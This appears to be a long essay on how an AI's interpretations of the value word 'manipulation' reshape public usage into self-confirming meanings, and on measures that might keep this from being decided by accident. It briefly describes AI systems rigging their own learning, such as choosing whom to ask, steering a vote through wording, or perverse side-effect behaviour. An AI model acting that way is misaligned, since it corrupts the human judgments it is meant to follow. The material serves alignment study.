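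An interval may be enough for a forecaster, but an AI talking to the man about his screening must choose a single interpretation, because it either asks him to imagine telling his daughter or doesn't. Heitzig objects that choosing the nearest stable fixed point, though it seems natural, can conflict with how people actually respond. Usage of 0.50 is closer to 0.27 than to 0.84, but the loop would take it to 0.84. The rule switches from 0.27 to 0.84 at about 0.55, halfway between them, while the real boundary is at 0.45.

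Developers could also describe both futures to people and let them vote. A population that had already settled on one usage would probably vote to keep it, so the timing would matter. The wording would matter too, and the AI shouldn't write the question. If it can predict how its interpretations change usage, it may also be able to predict how different wordings would change the vote, and it could then decide the result through its choice of wording while still forecasting that result correctly.

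## Whether the choice among self-confirming meanings is arbitrary

Suppose a scandal over charity letters pushes one country towards the strict meaning of "manipulation", while a similar country with the same AI keeps the lenient one. People call 84% of borderline emotional appeals manipulation in the strict country and 27% in the lenient one. Someone who learns about the scandal may call the difference arbitrary, which could mean that an accident caused it, that no reason favours either meaning, or that no fact makes either meaning correct. The scandal proves only the first of these.

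### What follows from an accidental cause

Suppose the man who has put off his cancer screening drops his keys behind a radiator and finds the clinic's letter there. He goes because he happened to find the letter, but he has as good a reason to go as if he had remembered on his own.

A science can start by luck and still make discoveries. Richard Boyd argues in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that scientific methods work only because the theories behind them are roughly true. Chemists rely on a theory of matter to decide which experiments to run and which new ideas to take seriously, so no neutral method could have picked out the first good theory. In Boyd's view, chemistry's methods became rational when seventeenth-century researchers adopted the theory that matter consists of small particles, and they might not have adopted it. Chemists have still learned a great deal about matter, because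 its structure doesn't depend on what they say about it. It is less clear that anything similarly independent constrains how people use the word "manipulation".

An inevitable outcome can be just as arbitrary. In the shape-naming experiment described earlier, large groups ended with similar categories, but they settled on "bunny" for a vague shape because more people thought of it, which doesn't make it the correct name.

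People can also have a reason to favour an outcome that no fact made correct beforehand. Nothing made the left the correct side of the road, but once everyone drives on the left, a driver has an excellent reason to do the same. A settled meaning of "manipulation" has some of this value, because people know what someone who complains of manipulation is alleging. But either the strict or the lenient meaning would have this advantage once people settled on it, so the advantage is a reason to keep a settled meaning, not a reason to choose one over the other in the first place.

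An accidental cause can be a reason to doubt a view, though it doesn't show that the view is wrong. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, G. A. Cohen (2000) noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a sharp distinction between sentences true by definition and sentences true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen had chosen Oxford over Harvard, and he admitted that he would probably have held the opposite view if he had chosen differently, even though philosophers at both universities could read the same arguments.

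People in the strict country who read about the scandal are in Cohen's position only if they think that what counts as manipulation doesn't depend on how people use the word. They should then wonder whether the scandal helped them recognize manipulation they would otherwise have missed, or led them to see it where there is none. If usage determines what the word covers, they have no reason for this doubt, because a different history would have changed what counts as manipulation along with their beliefs about it.

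### Reference to whatever regulates a word's use

Boyd thinks moral words refer in much the same way as "water" does. On his account, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include teaching, deference to experts and ways of recognising examples. The property then regulates the use of the word, even if nobody can define the word.

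This account might make every stable fixed point correct. In the lenient country, people learn from the AI which appeals count as manipulation, ask it about doubtful ones and pass its answers on. What they say becomes steadily truer of a narrow class of appeals, so that class seems to regulate their use of "manipulation". In the strict country, a broad class seems to regulate the word's use through the same mechanisms. The word would then refer to the narrow class in one country and the broad class in the other, and both populations would be right.

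Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection to this kind of theory. They imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" as people on Earth do, to judge actions and to decide what to do. Suppose that what maximises happiness regulates the use of the word on Earth, while what a person could will as a universal law regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. If a word refers to whatever regulates its use, an Earthling who calls an act good and a twin who denies it are talking about different properties, like speakers who use "water" for two different liquids. Yet they seem to disagree about whether the act is good.

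Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's usage that it cannot account for a real disagreement. Tying meaning to a group is harmless for "the national president is a crook", since two speakers from different nations may both be right about their own presidents. Moral words seem different. Suppose a visitor from each country hears the AI ask the man to imagine telling his daughter that he had waited. One calls this manipulation and the other disagrees. They take themselves to be arguing about whether the AI wronged him, and it would be odd to tell them that each had only described a local custom.

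Horgan and Timmons doubt that this requires another planet. They quote Hilary Putnam on his disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. The colleague thought all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both men had thought hard about their principles and tried to make them coherent, and Horgan and Timmons find it implausible that more coherence would lead them to agree. A theory that ties reference to each person's standards would therefore imply that the two weren't contradicting each other.

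They also consider whether moral words might get their meaning from truisms that all competent speakers accept, such as that if an action is wrong, all things considered, then one ought not to do it. These truisms have too little content to determine what a word refers to. Similarly, people in both countries would agree that manipulation is usually a bad way to influence someone, but that leaves open whether the remark about the daughter is manipulative.

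Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that this argument overlooks part of Boyd's theory. For a word to refer to a property, the mechanisms that keep its usage stable must also give people enough access to the property to learn more about it. Suppose people on the two planets keep reasoning about what is good, without bias or bad luck. If their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and Boyd's theory is compatible with their having disagreed about it. If their views never converge, they must differ in how they use the word, how accurate their early beliefs were or how reliable their reasoning is. It is then not obvious that they mean the same thing by "good", and the objection depends on this being obvious. Väyrynen adds that philosophers dispute whether two people must refer to the same property to disagree.

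This condition matters a lot for self-confirming meanings. In the sharpening loop, people in both countries would call 60% of borderline appeals manipulation if the AI had no influence. If the AI's influence counts as a distortion, like bias, the countries would converge without the distortion. So on Väyrynen's reading of Boyd, they could be talking about the same thing and making opposite mistakes about it, even if their usage is stable.

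But convergence at 60% isn't enough for this conclusion, since the two populations might agree only because they grew up with the same films and advertising. On Boyd's theory, their independent verdicts must also come from reasoning that improves with experience, for instance because people notice which appeals they later resent having listened to. An AI's influence isn't always a distortion, since a good teacher also changes how pupils use a word.

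### Meanings that attract words

Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, reply to Horgan and Timmons without requiring the two planets ever to converge. They draw on David Lewis, who argued in the 1980s that usage alone can't fix what words refer to. Everything people have ever called green is also "green if examined before 2100, and otherwise blue", but nobody means that by "green". Lewis answered that some properties are more eligible to be referred to than others, because they mark real similarities among things. A word refers to the candidate with the best combination of eligibility and fit with usage, so it can refer to an eligible property even when people's usage doesn't fit that property perfectly.

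If moral goodness is highly eligible, "good" could refer to it on both planets despite their different usage. For the two countries, the result depends on how much eligibility counts. Suppose, for illustration, that a meaning gets one point for each percentage point of a country's verdicts it fits. In the lenient country, a narrow meaning of "manipulation" scores 95 and a broad one 60, and in the strict country the scores are reversed. If the broad meaning gets an eligibility bonus of 20 points, the narrow one still wins in the lenient country by 95 to 80, and the word means different things in the two countries. If the bonus is 40, the broad meaning wins there too, by 100 to 95. People in the lenient country, and any AI that followed their usage, would then be wrong about many emotional appeals. Since the fixed point is stable, nothing in their usage would correct the error.

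Eligibility probably rules out strange meanings, such as one that covers emotional appeals only on weekdays, but it may not decide between the strict meaning and the lenient one. People in the lenient country might use the word for hidden influence, while people in the strict country use it for influence that makes refusal uncomfortable. Both are real similarities among cases, and nobody knows how to measure which is greater.

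According to a review of his book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund raises a deeper problem: one property could be more fundamental to the structure of the world than another and still matter less to what people should do. For instance, if physiologists found a clean division between remarks that raise a listener's pulse and remarks that don't, that would be a poor reason to let "manipulation" refer to the first group.

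Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, derives the stability of "wrong" from a theory of how to interpret a thinker from scratch, together with assumptions about what is actually wrong, rather than from Lewis's kind of eligibility. An interpreter might then read both countries as concerned with the same wrong done to the listener, because that makes the best sense of how they treat manipulators. This could explain why the visitors disagree, but the interpreter has to start with a moral view, which could itself come from one of the two countries.

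### Outcomes that vindicate themselves in retrospect

According to temporal externalism, later usage can help fix what a word already meant. Jackman defends this view with the example of a zebra species whose members have striped feet in Kenya but not in Zimbabwe. "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, is true in our history, because the name ended up covering only the Kenyan animals. It would have been false if the name had ended up covering the whole species. Later naturalists helped settle which claim the speaker had made, without causing anything to happen in 1820, much as the 1996 election settled whether someone who predicted in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected was right.

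This means that each outcome of the loop would confirm itself. An early AI that treated the remark about the daughter as harmless would be right if usage settles at 27%, but its critics would be right if usage settles at 84%. Historians in either future could look back honestly and find that their own society had come to understand manipulation better. An AI that could foresee its influence could also make its current verdicts true by steering later usage towards them.

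Two limits on Jackman's view remove much of this vindication. Later usage counts only if it develops one of the meanings that were open to speakers at the time. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, and the modern usage doesn't make those earlier speakers wrong, because the meaning changed. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* also separates changes that people make for epistemic reasons, roughly because they have learned something, from changes they make for practical reasons. Only epistemic changes bear on what a word meant earlier. The change in the lenient country might count if people stopped objecting to emotional appeals because they found that such appeals helped them understand their own risks, but probably not if they just got used to them.

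Jackman's exception for communities that split has a strange result. If two countries with a shared past came to use a word differently, neither could claim to know what their ancestors meant by it. But the whole world could still make that claim if it had settled on a single meaning through the same sort of accident, only because a possible split never happened.

Hartry Field's notion of partial reference, which Jackman discusses as a rival to his own theory, is a more modest way to treat the early years. It allows a word to refer partly to each of several things. A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So before usage settled, it was true that inventing a deadline is manipulation, but neither true nor false that the remark about the daughter is manipulation. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive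 argument for either theory over the other. Under partial reference, later generations can still choose a meaning, but they can't claim that their ancestors already had it.

### How judges present a history of rulings

Courts deal with the same problem openly. Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of how judges develop a rule under common law, where earlier decisions take the place of a written code. A judge decides which past rulings count as precedents, presents them as the gradual discovery of a rule that was there from the start, and applies that rule to the new case. Later judges do the same, and may decide that her ruling isn't a precedent.

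Historians of science make similar choices. Physicists say that early researchers who pictured the electron quite wrongly were still talking about electrons. Chemists say that phlogiston, a substance supposedly released when things burn, never existed, though they could have said that people who believed in it were talking about oxygen and had some false beliefs about it. According to the Topos Institute's explanation, whether earlier researchers count as talking about the same thing as later ones depends partly on which predecessors we decide to honour.

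A lenient judge in one country and a strict judge in the other could each write a convincing history of "manipulation" from the same past cases. Suppose people had accepted graphic warnings on cigarettes, condemned a cult recruiter who wept with his recruits, and disagreed about a charity's photographs. The lenient judge would treat the warnings as the leading precedent, say the recruiter was condemned because his tears were false, and conclude that truthful appeals to emotion had always been acceptable. The strict judge would treat the recruiter's case as the leading precedent and call the warnings an exception for public health.

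Unlike Jackman's speakers, Brandom's judge must give reasons for her selection, and later judges may reject them. This requirement can expose a bad history, such as one that ignores every case in which someone complained. But two careful judges in different countries may both meet the standard and still settle on different meanings. Each judge's agreement with her own predecessors then gives the two countries no common ground for choosing between those meanings. A fluent history is also weaker evidence when an AI can write one for either side.

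### The case that no meaning is privileged

Constructivists about value hold that truths about what is good or right depend on the attitudes of those who value things. Horgan and Timmons mention the version on which a moral theory is true because it fits best with people's other beliefs. If the strict meaning fits everything else that people in the strict country believe and care about, it is correct for them, and the lenient meaning may be correct for their neighbours in the same way. Sharon Street, a prominent constructivist, accepts the implication that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torture for its own sake would have reason to torture people.

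Even so, not every fixed point is acceptable under constructivism, because a usage can be stable but incoherent. People in the strict country might call nearly every truthful emotional appeal manipulation, and also believe that a good doctor sometimes has to frighten a patient who is ignoring a lump. If they never compared the two beliefs, the loop would keep their usage at 84%, even though by their own standards they need to reconcile them.

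In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund observes that the concepts people use to value and prescribe are historically contingent, and asks what could make some better than others. Eklund (2026) restates the resulting problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. Suppose a person knows that she ought to do one thing but ought* to do another, where "ought*" is a rival community's concept with the same role in decisions. Which should she do?

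A speaker who asks which concept she should use is asking in her own vocabulary, so the question seems biased towards her concept, "ought". The same problem arises for a community with a rival concept, "ought*", when it asks which concept it ought* to use. Each side can expect to approve of its own concept. Some people accept that each side just picks and that no further question remains. Eklund's target is the ardent realist, who thinks there is a further question with an objective answer, though it may be impossible to put into words. According to the review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Eklund thinks the ardent realist's only potentially defensible option is to deny that such rivals are possible, because a concept with the role of "ought" could refer to only one thing, but he finds serious difficulties in that reply too.

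A split over the meaning of "manipulation" is easier to discuss than a split over "ought". The strict and lenient countries may still share the word "ought", in which case they can stop arguing about "manipulation" and ask whether an AI ought to make the remark about the daughter. That question is neutral between them unless their uses of "ought", "reason" and "fair" have drifted apart too. An AI that followed usage for only one value word would do less damage to people's ability to discuss the result than one that followed usage for all of them.

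Even a complete theory of which fact makes a meaning correct might leave open what there is reason to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a hypothetical visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has moral knowledge in both vocabularies. She knows what is right in Earth's sense and in the twins' sense, and still has to decide which knowledge to act on. Similarly, suppose philosophers proved that "manipulation" refers to the narrow class in one country and the broad class in the other. A company that sells the same AI in both would know what the word means in each place and could still ask how its AI should talk to people.

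### Comparing meanings by each other's standards

One way to look for reasons is to have each population judge the other's country. People from the strict country would say that the lenient country, where the AI makes nearly all borderline appeals, is full of manipulation. People from the lenient country would find hardly any manipulation in the strict one, so the strict country has less manipulation by both standards.

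This result is less impressive than it looks, because comparing only how much of something there is favours caution whenever the word names something to avoid. An AI that never appeals to emotion manipulates no more than the others by any standard. People from the lenient country would also point out that the strict country's AI gave the man his survival figures and let him go home. Once the two populations compare everything they care about, each may prefer its own situation, and then the comparison favours neither.

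With more than two meanings, the verdicts can also go round in a circle. Suppose there are three countries, and in each the AI uses only one kind of borderline appeal, namely fear, guilt or flattery. People are used to the kind they hear and object to the other two, but not equally. The table gives the share of appeals of each kind that they call manipulation:

| Where the AI uses only | Fear | Guilt | Flattery |
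|---|---|---|---|
| fear | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| guilt | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| flattery | 60% | 90% | 10% |

Each of these meanings is self-confirming if the AI avoids whatever most people call manipulation. If they are compared in pairs, with one vote for each country's standards, fear beats guilt by two votes to one, because the flattery country also minds fear less than guilt. Guilt beats flattery by two to one, and flattery beats fear by two to one. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. Excluding the two countries whose meanings are being compared doesn't break the cycle, because the remaining country sides with the majority in each case.

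The winner by elimination then depends on the order of the comparisons. If fear is compared with guilt first, fear wins and then loses to flattery. If guilt is compared with flattery first, guilt wins and then loses to fear. Whichever meaning enters last wins, so a test that was supposed to make the choice independent of history makes it depend on the history of the comparisons.

Averages don't settle the matter here either, because each kind of appeal averages 53% across the countries. If the guilt country called only 70% of fear appeals manipulation, the average for fear would fall to 47%, which would break the tie in favor of fear. But comparing averages this way is only fair if 70% in one country reflects the same amount of disapproval as 70% in another. Otherwise, a population that used the word "manipulation" more freely would have more influence on the result for no good reason.

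Cross-evaluation is still useful when its result is clear. If people at every other fixed point, and many at this one, would be appalled by what the AI does here, that is a reason to leave this fixed point, and the reason comes from outside the usage that the AI itself produced.

### Whether people could understand and contest the change

A second approach is to judge a meaning by how the population arrived at it. Two countries might both reach 27%, one after years of public argument about emotional appeals in medicine, the other because people stopped noticing them. Only people in the first country had a chance to see the change and resist it. If the complaint about arbitrariness is really about power, this difference matters more than the shared figure.

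Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers define freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. A company that could change what counts as manipulation without answering to anyone would have such power. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people have often been wrong about important questions and should keep the means to correct themselves. His argument counts against an AI that changes a word's meaning without people noticing, and equally against one that prevents people from changing it for good reasons.

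People can mistake an AI's choices for their own, as many analysts did in the Anthropic experiment, so asking them afterwards whether the change was their own isn't enough. A better test would record their verdicts before and after, show them how the verdicts had moved, tell them what the AI had been doing, and then ask whether they still stood by the new ones.

Challenges to a meaning must also be able to succeed. In the sharpening loop, the strict meaning is much harder to dislodge than the lenient one, so critics of the strict meaning would need much more support even if their arguments were just as good. Yet both meanings could look equally open to challenge on paper, with the same complaints form and public consultation.

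Explicit definitions can also weaken people's ability to object. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how people come to pursue scores and metrics in place of the richer values they stand for. A student who cared about learning starts to care about grades and pays less attention to what they don't measure. An official score for manipulation could have the same effect. If it counted only false statements and hidden motives, people who checked each conversation against it might stop noticing when truthful remarks wore someone down.

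The main weakness of this approach is that it may rely on the disputed word "manipulation", since a fair process is presumably one in which nobody manipulated the public. If the lenient country's debate was full of truthful emotional appeals, some from the AI, then the debate was fair by the lenient standard, but by the strict standard the AI manipulated people into the lenient meaning. Some of the conditions avoid this problem, because observers from both countries could check whether the AI disclosed its aims, whether people heard from opponents and whether they could have switched to another system. Those conditions rule out the worst processes, but a population could meet all of them and end at either fixed point.

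### What people would endorse after reflection

The remaining approach is to work out what people would choose if they thought about it properly. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a powerful AI should act on a version of this. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. It is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

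Yudkowsky knew that such an extrapolation might not give a single answer. He used "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases in which they contradict themselves. A person is muddled about a banana if he would complain about not getting it but wouldn't want it once he had it. The users who react against their companion app whichever way it behaves are also muddled. Self-confirming meanings create the opposite difficulty. People would be content with whichever one they got, so we can't use their contentment to choose which one to give them.

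Where humanity's future is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also didn't want it to decide by simple majority, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear preference of 10%. He set a lower bar for stopping something than for bringing it about, because an extrapolation that people today can't follow is safer as a warning than as an instruction. That lower bar might favour the strict meaning of "manipulation", under which the AI holds back. But the distinction between stopping and acting is hard to apply to the man and his screening, because by holding back the AI may let him die of something treatable.

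The extrapolation also contains its own loop. Yudkowsky wanted it to include how people influence each other, because nobody forms values alone. The imagined people would therefore argue about emotional appeals, copy each other's verdicts and perhaps settle on a meaning that depends on who spoke first. He hoped the extrapolation would leave out social forces that people would not want included, such as the pull of trashy television. But the two countries disagree in part about whether it should include emotional appeals.

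Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) examines this kind of difficulty. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they can lead to different values. Even a single procedure may give different results depending on the order in which the person meets arguments and experiences. Suppose someone first hears that fear can be an accurate response to a real danger, and later that an adviser who picks words for their effect is treating the listener as a thing to be moved. She may come to see the point about advisers as a warning about liars. If she hears that point first, she may come to see the one about fear as an excuse for choosing words that way.

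*moral twin earth* (2011) poses a related dilemma for anyone who hopes that reflection will find the one correct morality. If ideal reflection means only following a good procedure, such as removing contradictions and learning the facts, then people with different starting points may reach different coherent views. If it means having the right moral responses, then all ideal thinkers will agree, but only because someone has already decided which responses are right.

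How serious this is for "manipulation" depends on how much the results of reflection would vary, which researchers could partly investigate. They could, for example, have 100 groups from each country reflect for a month without the AI, giving every group the same facts and arguments in random order. If 95 groups from each country ended with the strict meaning, that would be a strong reason to favour it that didn't depend on the scandal. If nearly all the groups kept the meaning they had started with, reflection would only have refined the meanings that history had produced. If the groups from each country split evenly, the result would depend on the order of the arguments rather than on where the groups had started.

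Reflection would probably narrow the range of meanings even if it didn't lead everyone to the same one. It is hard to imagine a group that learns more, thinks longer and comes to believe that inventing a deadline isn't manipulation. The remaining disagreement would be about truthful remarks, and perhaps only some of those. In such cases, Carlsmith thinks a person may have to decide what to value instead of discovering it. The two countries would then have to decide what they want to use the word "manipulation" for, knowing that better-informed versions of themselves would have disagreed about it too.

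## Ways to keep accident from deciding what a value word means

Developers could intervene when the AI reads usage, when it settles on an interpretation, or when people respond to it. Nobody has tried any of the measures below on a value word, so this section uses the sharpening loop from earlier as a test case. In that loop, people would call 60% of borderline emotional appeals manipulation without the AI. With the AI, that share settles at 27% if it starts below about 45%, and at 84% if it starts above.

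### Fixing the meaning at a date

Developers could tell the AI to avoid whatever people meant by "manipulation" in 2021, before most of them had used a chatbot. Later usage would then not affect the AI's interpretation. If the AI read 2021 usage as 0.60 and exaggerated the majority as before, usage would settle at about 0.70 wherever it started.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the advantage with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written, whereas an agent that has to maximise the reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write that reward itself.

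Some lawyers read constitutions in this way. In *The Fixation Thesis* (2015), Solum argues that the meaning of a constitutional text is fixed when it is written. One of his examples is "domestic violence", which in the US Constitution means riots and rebellions within a state, not violence in the home. But *Why Constitutional Meaning is not Necessarily Fixed* (2017) replies that the meaning of some parts of a constitution can plausibly evolve by itself. The meaning of "manipulation" could evolve too. Someone who condemned manipulation in 2021 may have meant to condemn every way of manipulating a listener, including ways that nobody had invented yet.

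The main drawback of fixing a word's meaning at an earlier date is that old mistakes become permanent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns the initial values of a man called Charlie and then optimises for them. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Keeping the 2021 meaning of "manipulation" would likewise preserve whatever oversights people had in 2021.

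Freezing people's usage as well as the AI's would be worse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose points when the world departs from its starting state. In one simulation, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. An AI penalised whenever people's usage moved away from its 2021 level might similarly argue with people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

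Using a fixed date doesn't remove accident either. Suppose a popular film about a doctor who frightens patients into treatment had pushed usage down to 0.40 in 2021. The AI would then hold usage at about 0.38 instead of 0.70, long after people had forgotten the film. Averaging usage over ten years would reduce this risk.

Cases that hardly arose before the cutoff date, such as truthful emotional appeals by machines, are harder because somebody has to extend the old usage to them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts rules that judges use for reading laws to the principles that guide AI systems. One rule is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to prefer the reading that furthers the text's purpose, and a third is to presume that the drafters deliberately left out whatever they didn't mention. Under the third rule, an AI could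 conclude that machines can't manipulate anyone, because the manipulators in the old examples are all people.

Recovering past usage is possible but difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on text from before 1931. Yet the model sometimes gives anachronistic answers, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*. Later usage could also have entered through the chat version's training, in which a language model judged its answers, according to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, restricted their model's answers to vocabulary from historical documents, but an old word can still carry a new meaning.

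*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to answer as if it were 2021, though easier, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Even a perfect model of old texts would have gaps, because written records are a biased sample of what people did, as *Chronologic* (2026) points out. For example, a man who thought his mother's letters were manipulative may never have written that down.

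### What people would have meant without the AI

A fixed date ignores what people would have learned since then even without the AI. Developers could instead tell the AI to follow what people would mean by "manipulation" today if it had never influenced them. In a third version of the envelope, the agent maximises the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

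Armstrong and colleagues show what can go wrong without this protection. In their example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking a parent and following the advice. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking pays better, so a child who wants high rewards asks the mother. The child has then chosen the answer while appearing to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts the learner can't change, as when both parents are certain to agree.

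They tested this with a simulated agent that could walk to either parent, to money worth 10 points or to a stethoscope worth 1 point. Each step lost it 0.1 points. When the parents disagreed, the riggable agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, although it already knew her answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and took the money while its goal was still officially undecided. An AI that could choose whom to ask about emotional appeals might similarly ask charity fundraisers and avoid people who had left cults.

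The counterfactual agent did neither of these things, but only because the researchers had given it a default route, which led to the mother. Her answer therefore counted as correct, and the father's would have if the default route had led to him. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

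For a value word, the default is a whole alternative history, and there are several to choose from. In a history with no AI at all, people would have no settled view about emotional appeals by machines, which is what the developers want to know about. In a history missing only this company's AI, people would have learned from its competitors' AIs. If every company used that default, each AI would defer to usage that the others had influenced. Any of these histories would also contain its own accidents, such as scandals and films, so the default removes only the AI's amplification of them.

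Carroll and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a mathematical model of people whose preferences change. They measure an AI's influence against a person's "natural" preferences, meaning those the person would have developed if the AI had always done nothing, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say what doing nothing means in practice. The comparison is still useful when, for example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now and love afterwards. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each moment by the preferences he has then, would convert him, because he loses 100 points at first but gains 100 at each later step, while an AI that follows his natural preferences would leave him alone.

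But following natural preferences doesn't prevent all influence. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but never tries, and he would dislike the life if he did. An AI that serves his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now hates it. Similarly, an AI could follow the counterfactual meaning of "manipulation" perfectly and still change what actual people mean by the word, and they might then object to how the AI treats them. Following natural preferences also means not helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone.

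Krakovna and colleagues found a further problem with agents that are penalised for changing what would have happened without them. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. An AI with this penalty might help people to recognise a new kind of fraud and then try to make them forget it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that moment, so each effect counts only once. For a value word, however, all the AI's past influence would become part of the baseline, so usage could drift a long way in small steps.

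### Judgments from people who haven't seen the AI's answer

Developers can at least hide the AI's answer from the raters who check it, since they tend to accept suggested labels when they see them. In Hardt's model of training on mixed data, described earlier, a small but steady share of independent judgments is enough to make the AI use a word as independent judges do.

The AI converges to the usage of whoever supplies the independent judgments. Suppose 90% of the training data repeats the AI's own verdicts and 10% comes from people who avoid AI. If those people call 80% of borderline appeals manipulation, the AI will end up doing the same, even if everyone else would have said 55% without its influence. People who avoid AI may well be unusually suspicious of machines, so choosing representative raters matters more than finding many.

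There will always be people who haven't seen the AI's verdict on a particular appeal. Fewer people will have never discussed such appeals with an AI, and eventually there may be nobody who hasn't learned from someone who has. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare human data from before 2022 with steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments needed because it was less radioactive. They warn that date stamps are easy to alter and suggest that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold the clean data and charge for access.

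A much smaller archive might be enough for a value word. Researchers could ask several thousand people now to judge a wide range of appeals and explain their verdicts, then deposit the answers with someone who can prove when the answers arrived. The explanations would help later readers extend the verdicts to new cases, but the archive would eventually have all the faults of a fixed date.

Researchers could also pay people to stop using AI for a month before asking them what "manipulation" means. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a randomised study that removed people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. A similar study of AI would show how much of its influence on people's answers wears off in a month, but not what they would have thought if they had never used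 it.

### Slower updates and weaker sharpening

Slower updates protect the sharpening loop against brief disturbances without moving either of its fixed points. Suppose a scandal raises usage from 0.27 to 0.47 for one round. If developers retrain the AI fully on the new usage, usage goes on to reach 0.84. If each new version moves only a quarter of the way towards the latest usage, the AI's reading rises to 0.32, and usage returns to 0.27. This protection fails if the scandal keeps adding 0.20 for four rounds.

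The drawback is that an AI that is slow to update responds as slowly to a discovery as to a scandal. If people started to object to an emotional appeal because doctors had found that it put patients off treatment, the AI would keep making the appeal for longer. It would also take longer to correct a mistake its developers made at launch.

Weaker sharpening can remove the second fixed point. If the AI raised the odds of each verdict to the power of 1.5 instead of cubing them, the loop would have only one fixed point, at about 0.73.

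An AI may sharpen less if it estimates how many people would call an appeal manipulation instead of giving its own verdict. But it still has to decide whether to ask the man who is putting off his cancer screening to imagine telling his daughter. If it chose at random in proportion to usage, it would ask some men and not others without a reason it could give them. If it always held back, it would teach by example that such remarks are unacceptable, even while accurately reporting that people disagree. Weaker sharpening also fails if people themselves exaggerate the majority's view, because the loop can then have several fixed points even with a faithful AI.

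### Measuring the AI's influence

Developers who knew how strongly the AI influenced usage could decide whether they needed any of these measures. As described earlier, three successive models are enough to estimate β in Hardt's linear model. They also reveal the stable part, which is what remains of each new model after subtracting β times the previous one, and therefore the fixed point. Suppose developers retrain without any penalty, and the models put the share of borderline appeals that count as manipulation at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.65:

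- The changes are 0.30 and 0.15, so β = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.
- The stable part is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40.
- The fixed point is 0.40 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

The third model fits, since 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. Hardt points out that developers could then stop retraining and go straight to the fixed point. This would save time, but if β differed between kinds of appeal, they would sooner reach a result the AI had distorted.

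The three numbers also aren't enough to work out what people would say without the AI. The stable part is the stable signal multiplied by its strength, α, and we can't calculate both from a single share. If people's verdicts are half their own and half the AI's, α is 0.5 and their independent usage is 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.80. If the AI's influence is added to the verdicts they would have given anyway, α is 1 and their independent usage is 0.40.

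Outside changes in usage spoil the estimate, as noted earlier, and the models themselves don't reveal such changes. All the rows in this table produce the same three models, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.65:

| Influence, β | Stable part in the first and second retraining | Where the loop settles if the stable part then stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.65 |

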